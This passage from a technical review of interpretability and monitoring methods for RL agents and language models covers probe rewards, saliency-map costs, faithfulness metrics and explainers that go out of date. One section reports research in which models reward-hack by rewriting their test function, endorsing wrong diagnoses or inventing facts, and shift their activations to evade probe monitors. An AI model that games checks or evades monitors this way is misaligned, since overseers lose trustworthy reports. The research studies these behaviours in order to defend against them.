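- **35 points** came from leaving the fixes in the text, which made the claims that followed more accurate.

Only the first part remains if the probes are switched off after training. The original model, with the same monitoring and its fixes left in the text, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, attributes 24.9 points of that to the effect on later claims. More than half of the headline figure therefore did not require reinforcement learning. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not simply become more cautious.

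Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler method, Gemma's own written ratings. Each method picked the best of 256 fixes written by the original model, and the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only given a prompt. A fairer comparison would use a text-only classifier trained on the same labels. The researchers also compared the two methods only for choosing between answers, and didn't train a model on the written ratings.

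### What happens to a probe under pressure

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to change the monitor's reading without changing its own behaviour. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model in training, which could then affect its reward only through what it wrote. After training, the probes selected equally good fixes whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's. The researchers checked this on one training run and warn that longer optimisation might change the result.

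Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, put probes under more direct pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole. The model could write its own version of the function that tests its answers and pass without solving the problem. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten runs.

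They then penalised every response flagged by a monitor, which was either a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks or a larger language model that read the code. With either monitor, the model being trained still learned to hack in most runs.

The rewards help explain why. A response that passes earns 3.5 points, and a flag subtracts 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average, less than the average of about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If it catches only half, a hack earns 2 points on average. The deception probe caught 51% of hacks in a test before training, so hacking would have earned more than honest attempts even if the model had never learned to evade the probe.

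Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping correct labels, which left no pattern for the model to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, and the researchers conclude that robustness matters more than accuracy. But the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy caught about 70% of hacks, while the probe, with 76% accuracy, caught 51%. This gap may explain some of the difference in their results.

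They measured evasion directly through *representation drift*, the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's. If a hack scores 0.8 on the original model's activations and 0.5 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.3. In runs with the deception probe, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Its activations shifted once hacking was common, and the average drift was −0.24.

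Wong and colleagues trained a better probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, no hacking broke out and the probe did not drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking but became less accurate, with drift reaching −0.32. An engineer looking only at the model's behaviour would have missed the drift.

The language model judge also lost accuracy, by 43% over three runs. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same responses. In the monitored runs, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. Features like this were only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so they probably explain little of the loss.

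### Penalise, filter or change the problems

A stronger penalty suppressed hacking more but tended to cause more drift. In 40% of runs with the strongest penalties, the model degenerated into giving only wrong answers while shifting its activations to avoid the probe. Dropping the responses flagged by a probe from training, instead of penalising them, prevented drift, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Dropping the responses flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

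Using easier problems was one of the most useful changes, and it needed no monitor. When Wong and colleagues chose problems that the model could initially solve 49% of the time instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack. Honest attempts earned more reward on these problems, so the model had less to gain from the loophole.

They combined several of these changes in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved probe and judge each cut hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task, where the hack was to invent details, the improved judge, which reads the text, cut hacking by 86 points, while the improved probe, which reads the activations, cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those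 that emerged during training.

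## Which explanations can be given live: speed against faithfulness

A monitor that penalises reward hacks has to score each response before the next update, but an engineer watching for faults can wait longer. In the Walker2d runs that Bu and colleagues studied, Q-value growth gave a median of about 45,000 steps' warning, so an explanation that took a few thousand steps to compute could still have arrived in time. Speed is not the only requirement, since some methods need labels or later checkpoints, and some produce more than a person can read.

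### The cost of a saliency map

A blur map of the kind Greydanus and colleagues made requires the network to process 256 blurred copies of the frame. The policy's map and the critic's use the same copies, because one network computes both outputs. A plain gradient map needs one backward pass.

For a run of 10 million steps, the totals are:

| Frames explained | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
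| 50 frames at each of 100 checkpoints | 1.28 million forward passes | 5,000 backward passes |
| Every step | 2.56 billion forward passes | 10 million backward passes |

Suppose a PPO agent trains on each step four times, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Choosing actions and updating the network then take as much compute as 130 million forward passes. Blur maps for every step would take about 20 times as much compute as the training, while making them at the checkpoints would add about 1%. Gradient maps for every step would add about 15%.

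Huber and colleagues measured actual times for DQN agents on a single graphics card. They also scored the maps with an *insertion test*, which starts from a completely hidden frame and uncovers the pixels in order of importance. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the network's output for its original action rises early, and the area under the curve is large. To tune each method, they combined several versions of this test into one score. The blurring method gave these results:

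| Blur radius and spacing, in pixels | Seconds per map | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.84 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 5.79 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Beyond a radius of 2, faster maps scored lower. Covering the frame with black patches had the same trade-off, scoring 6.76 at 10.9 seconds per map and 2.33 at 2.8 seconds. Huber and colleagues' main comparison allowed each method only three seconds per map, so it may understate how well the slower settings can score.

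Small blurs work out to about 3.3 milliseconds per copy. At that rate, the checkpoint maps would take about 70 minutes, and maps for every step would take about 98 days. Newer hardware, or processing many copies at once, would shorten both. Perturbation maps are therefore too slow to explain every step but fast enough to explain a sample of frames during a run.

### What a faithfulness score measures

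The insertion test has to hide pixels somehow, and the choice affects which maps do well. Huber and colleagues used either black or random noise. These are their Q-value results for *Frostbite*, where higher is better:

| Map | Tested with black | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Made with grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Each kind of map scored well on one test but no better than a random map on the other. A high score may therefore mainly show that the test and the explanation alter the frame in similar ways. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, also uses two kinds of perturbation because such scores depend on which kind is used.

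Two reasonable definitions of faithfulness can disagree even when both hide pixels the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are *sufficiency*, which measures how much of the model's confidence is lost when only the named features remain, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much is lost when those features are removed.

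Take an invented Pong agent that can get the same information from the ball or from the opponent's paddle. Each object counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden, and the agent's confidence in its move is

0.6 × max(ball, opponent's paddle) + 0.4 × own paddle

| Explanation | Confidence lost if only this remains (lower is better) | Confidence lost if this is hidden (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "The ball" | 0.4 | 0 |
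| "Its own paddle" | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The ball is the better explanation by the first measure but the worse one by the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose a criterion that suits the explanation's purpose. An engineer who wants to know what would make this agent fail should hide objects from it, including the ball and the opponent's paddle at the same time.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bears on the claim that an explanation method can be fast without being less faithful. It compared three gradient-based methods with two perturbation methods on Breakout and Pong, and concluded that the gradient-based ones are significantly more faithful. In Breakout, adding slight noise to the pixels a method ranked highest changed the output by 1.75 to 1.81 for the gradient-based methods, and by 1.23 and 1.37 for the perturbation methods. In Pong, the two groups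 overlapped on this measure.

There are two reasons to discount the result. Adding slight noise tests almost the same thing a gradient measures, which is the effect of a very small change. The researchers also ranked pixels both by signed score and by absolute size, and kept whichever result was better. That could help only methods that produce negative scores, and the two perturbation methods produce none.

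The benchmark also shows that gradient-based methods aren't always fast. One of them, DeepSHAP, took 0.234 seconds per Breakout frame on a desktop PC. Another, GradientSHAP, took around 10 seconds per explanation in a basketball game with 520 input values.

No such score compares an explanation with the agent's true reasons, because nobody knows them. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) provide a test case whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradient-based explanations, and it reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games tested. Researchers can use it to check whether a method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick. But this tests explanations of the console, and a method that passes may still fail on a trained network. The console's exact logic also has no gradients,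 so the program's gradients are approximations.

### Masks built into the network

A network can produce its own map as it chooses an action. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, divide the frame into patches that don't overlap and compute a feature vector zᵢ for each. Two small layers turn each vector into a number eᵢ, and the network converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

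αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

It then multiplies each zᵢ by its weight αᵢ and passes the results on to later layers. The weights, drawn over the frame, form the mask. In ordinary image networks the patches overlap, so one object can affect several features and the mask may appear beside the object.

The mask needs no separate explainer and always comes from the current network. It also seems to do little harm to performance. After 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, the agents had a mean score of 944% of the human score and a median of 157%, compared with 922% and 140% for the baseline. (The published table appears to have the mean and median headings swapped.) A version without the later, overlapping layers had a mean of 896%, so those layers seem to make up for the restriction on the first ones.

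The evidence for faithfulness is weaker, because Pham and Cangelosi judged the masks by eye. The weights are part of the computation, but they don't measure influence. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a feature of size 10 passes on as much as a patch with a weight of 0.5 and a feature of size 2, and later layers may discard either one.

In another experiment, agents trained on either *Krull* or *Hero* still produced plausible masks on the other game. Pham and Cangelosi take this as a sign that the mask is reliable. It could also mean that the mask picks out conspicuous objects whether or not the agent has learned to use them.

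The masks were also least clear when training went wrong. In games such as *Tennis* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, some agents got stuck doing nothing and their masks blurred, so the researchers ran those games several times. An engineer might be able to tell from a blurred mask that an agent is stuck, but not why.

An engineer has to build the mask into the agent before training starts. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that this kind of attention can't explain an existing agent.

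### A copy with cleaner gradients

In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) train an easier-to-explain copy of an existing agent. Their example is a simulated car that receives a camera image every 0.05 seconds. A blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, so about 19 new images arrived before it was ready, and it marked places other vehicles had already left. A gradient map took 0.0021 seconds but was too noisy to interpret.

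They trained the copy to minimise

(gradient saliency where the blur map scores 0.1 or less) + α × (difference from the original policy)

The first term removes gradients from pixels that the blur maps mark as unimportant. The second keeps the copy's choices close to the original's, and the copy performed about as well. The copy's gradient maps are as fast to compute as the original's and look much like blur maps.

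To score the maps, Xing and colleagues used a small grid game in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. They assumed that the agent and the object are important and empty squares are not, then measured how reliably each map ranked the agent and object above the empty squares. A perfect score is 1.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient, original policy | 0.840 |
| Blur, original policy | 0.989 |
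| Guided Backpropagation, original policy | 0.993 |
| Gradient, distilled copy | 0.997 |

This measures agreement with human expectations, not faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation scored higher than blurring, yet its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights.

The clean maps explain the copy rather than the original network. The copy resisted four kinds of adversarial attack much better than the original. That is an advantage if the engineer deploys the copy, but it also shows that the two networks respond differently to altered images.

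Distillation is poorly suited to a run in progress because it starts from a finished policy. The driving task needed 2,500 blur maps, which would take about 40 minutes to compute at 0.97 seconds each, and the copy then had to be trained. An engineer would have to repeat both steps whenever the agent changed substantially.

### Explainers that go out of date

Another way to get quick explanations is to train a separate model to produce them. VisionMask, designed by Zuo and colleagues, takes a frame and outputs one saliency map per action. It is trained by feeding masked frames to the agent and checking which actions the agent then prefers. The agent stays fixed during this training, so each VisionMask model is fitted to one version of one agent.

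TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, fits a set of decision trees to the agent's choices and explains the trees. It works on named inputs rather than pixels, and took 0.003 seconds per explanation in the basketball game. In another game, it helped engineers find out why a computer-controlled fighter repeated a basic attack instead of following it with a special move. The explanation highlighted an input that marked the special move as unavailable, which the engineers traced to a programming bug. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the combination. However, the trees would need refitting whenever the policy changed.

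In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) measured how quickly an explainer goes out of date. Their method, FastSVERL, estimates *Shapley values*, which divide a change in output among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose an agent's probability of moving up is 0.5 given neither input, 0.8 given only the ball's position, 0.6 given only its paddle's position, and 1.0 given both. The ball's position adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The paddle's is 0.15.

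Calculating exact Shapley values for n inputs requires evaluating 2ⁿ combinations, or about 69 billion for 36 inputs. FastSVERL trains a network to predict the values in one forward pass. It can keep training that network alongside the agent, whereas a sampling method has to start again each time the policy changes.

The researchers tested this with a DQN agent on a code-breaking game with 8 inputs and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact values. With one or two explainer updates per policy update, the error jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, so the explanations were least accurate when the agent was learning fastest. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low. However, even 10 explainer updates per policy update could take more compute than training the agent, and a larger game might need a different ratio.

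An outdated explanation may also look normal. FastSVERL adjusts its raw outputs so that they always add up to the required total, even if the division among the inputs is wrong. An engineer could log the size of this adjustment as a warning sign. A more direct check is to compare the fast explanations with slow ones on a few frames. Computing ten blur maps every 10,000 steps would take 2.56 million passes over the whole run, a thousandth of the number needed to compute one at every step.

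Looking up similar snapshots raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Pong monitor ended with 221 active snapshots, so a lookup takes one forward pass and a few hundred comparisons. The lookup returns the nearest snapshots even when none is close, so it helps that Dao displays each match with its weight and similarity. Passing all 221 images through the current network would update their activations with less computation than one blur map takes, but the weights would still need refitting.

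### Methods that need the whole run

Some methods cannot run live, however fast they are. A sparse autoencoder fitted to activations from all checkpoints keeps its features comparable across them, but the engineer can't fit it until the last checkpoint exists. A crosscoder can compare the checkpoints saved so far, but adding a later one means retraining the crosscoder.

An engineer could instead fit a dictionary to the early checkpoints, freeze it and apply it live, but it would miss features that formed later. For language models, a dictionary from an earlier run might work on a new run that starts from the same pretrained model. It is unlikely to work across Pong agents that start from different random weights, because their features may point in unrelated directions.

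| Method | Main cost | Labels needed | What a person reads | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value growth | Almost none | None | One curve | Live |
| Rank, dormant units | Activations for a batch of inputs | None | One curve each | Live |
| Gradient map | One backward pass | None | One map per frame | Live |
| Blur map | 256 forward passes | None | One map per frame | Live, on a sample |
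| Built-in mask | Small extra layers | None | One map per frame | Live, if built in from the start |
| Snapshot lookup | Forward pass, comparisons and regular refitting | None | Three stored frames | Live, once the features have formed |
| FastSVERL | Frequent explainer updates | Named inputs | One number per input | Live, if kept up to date |
| Attention profile | Relevance maps for about 50 frames | Object positions | One share per object | Live, at intervals |
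| Probe | Fitting, then a weighted sum | Concept values | One number per concept | Live, with regular checks |
| Distilled copy | Blur maps and a new training run | None | One map per frame | Afterwards |
| Local learning coefficient | About 5 GPU-hours per checkpoint in the gridworld | None | One number | Usually afterwards |
| Shared sparse autoencoder | Activations from every checkpoint | Names for the features | A curve per feature | Afterwards |

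Explanations can take longer to read than to compute. Fifty maps at each of 100 checkpoints make 5,000 pictures, which would take a person about seven hours to look through at five seconds each. The attention profiles of Beylier and colleagues reduce the same frames to one curve per object. An engineer can read these curves in a minute, or set an alarm for when the opponent's paddle gets too large a share of the attention.
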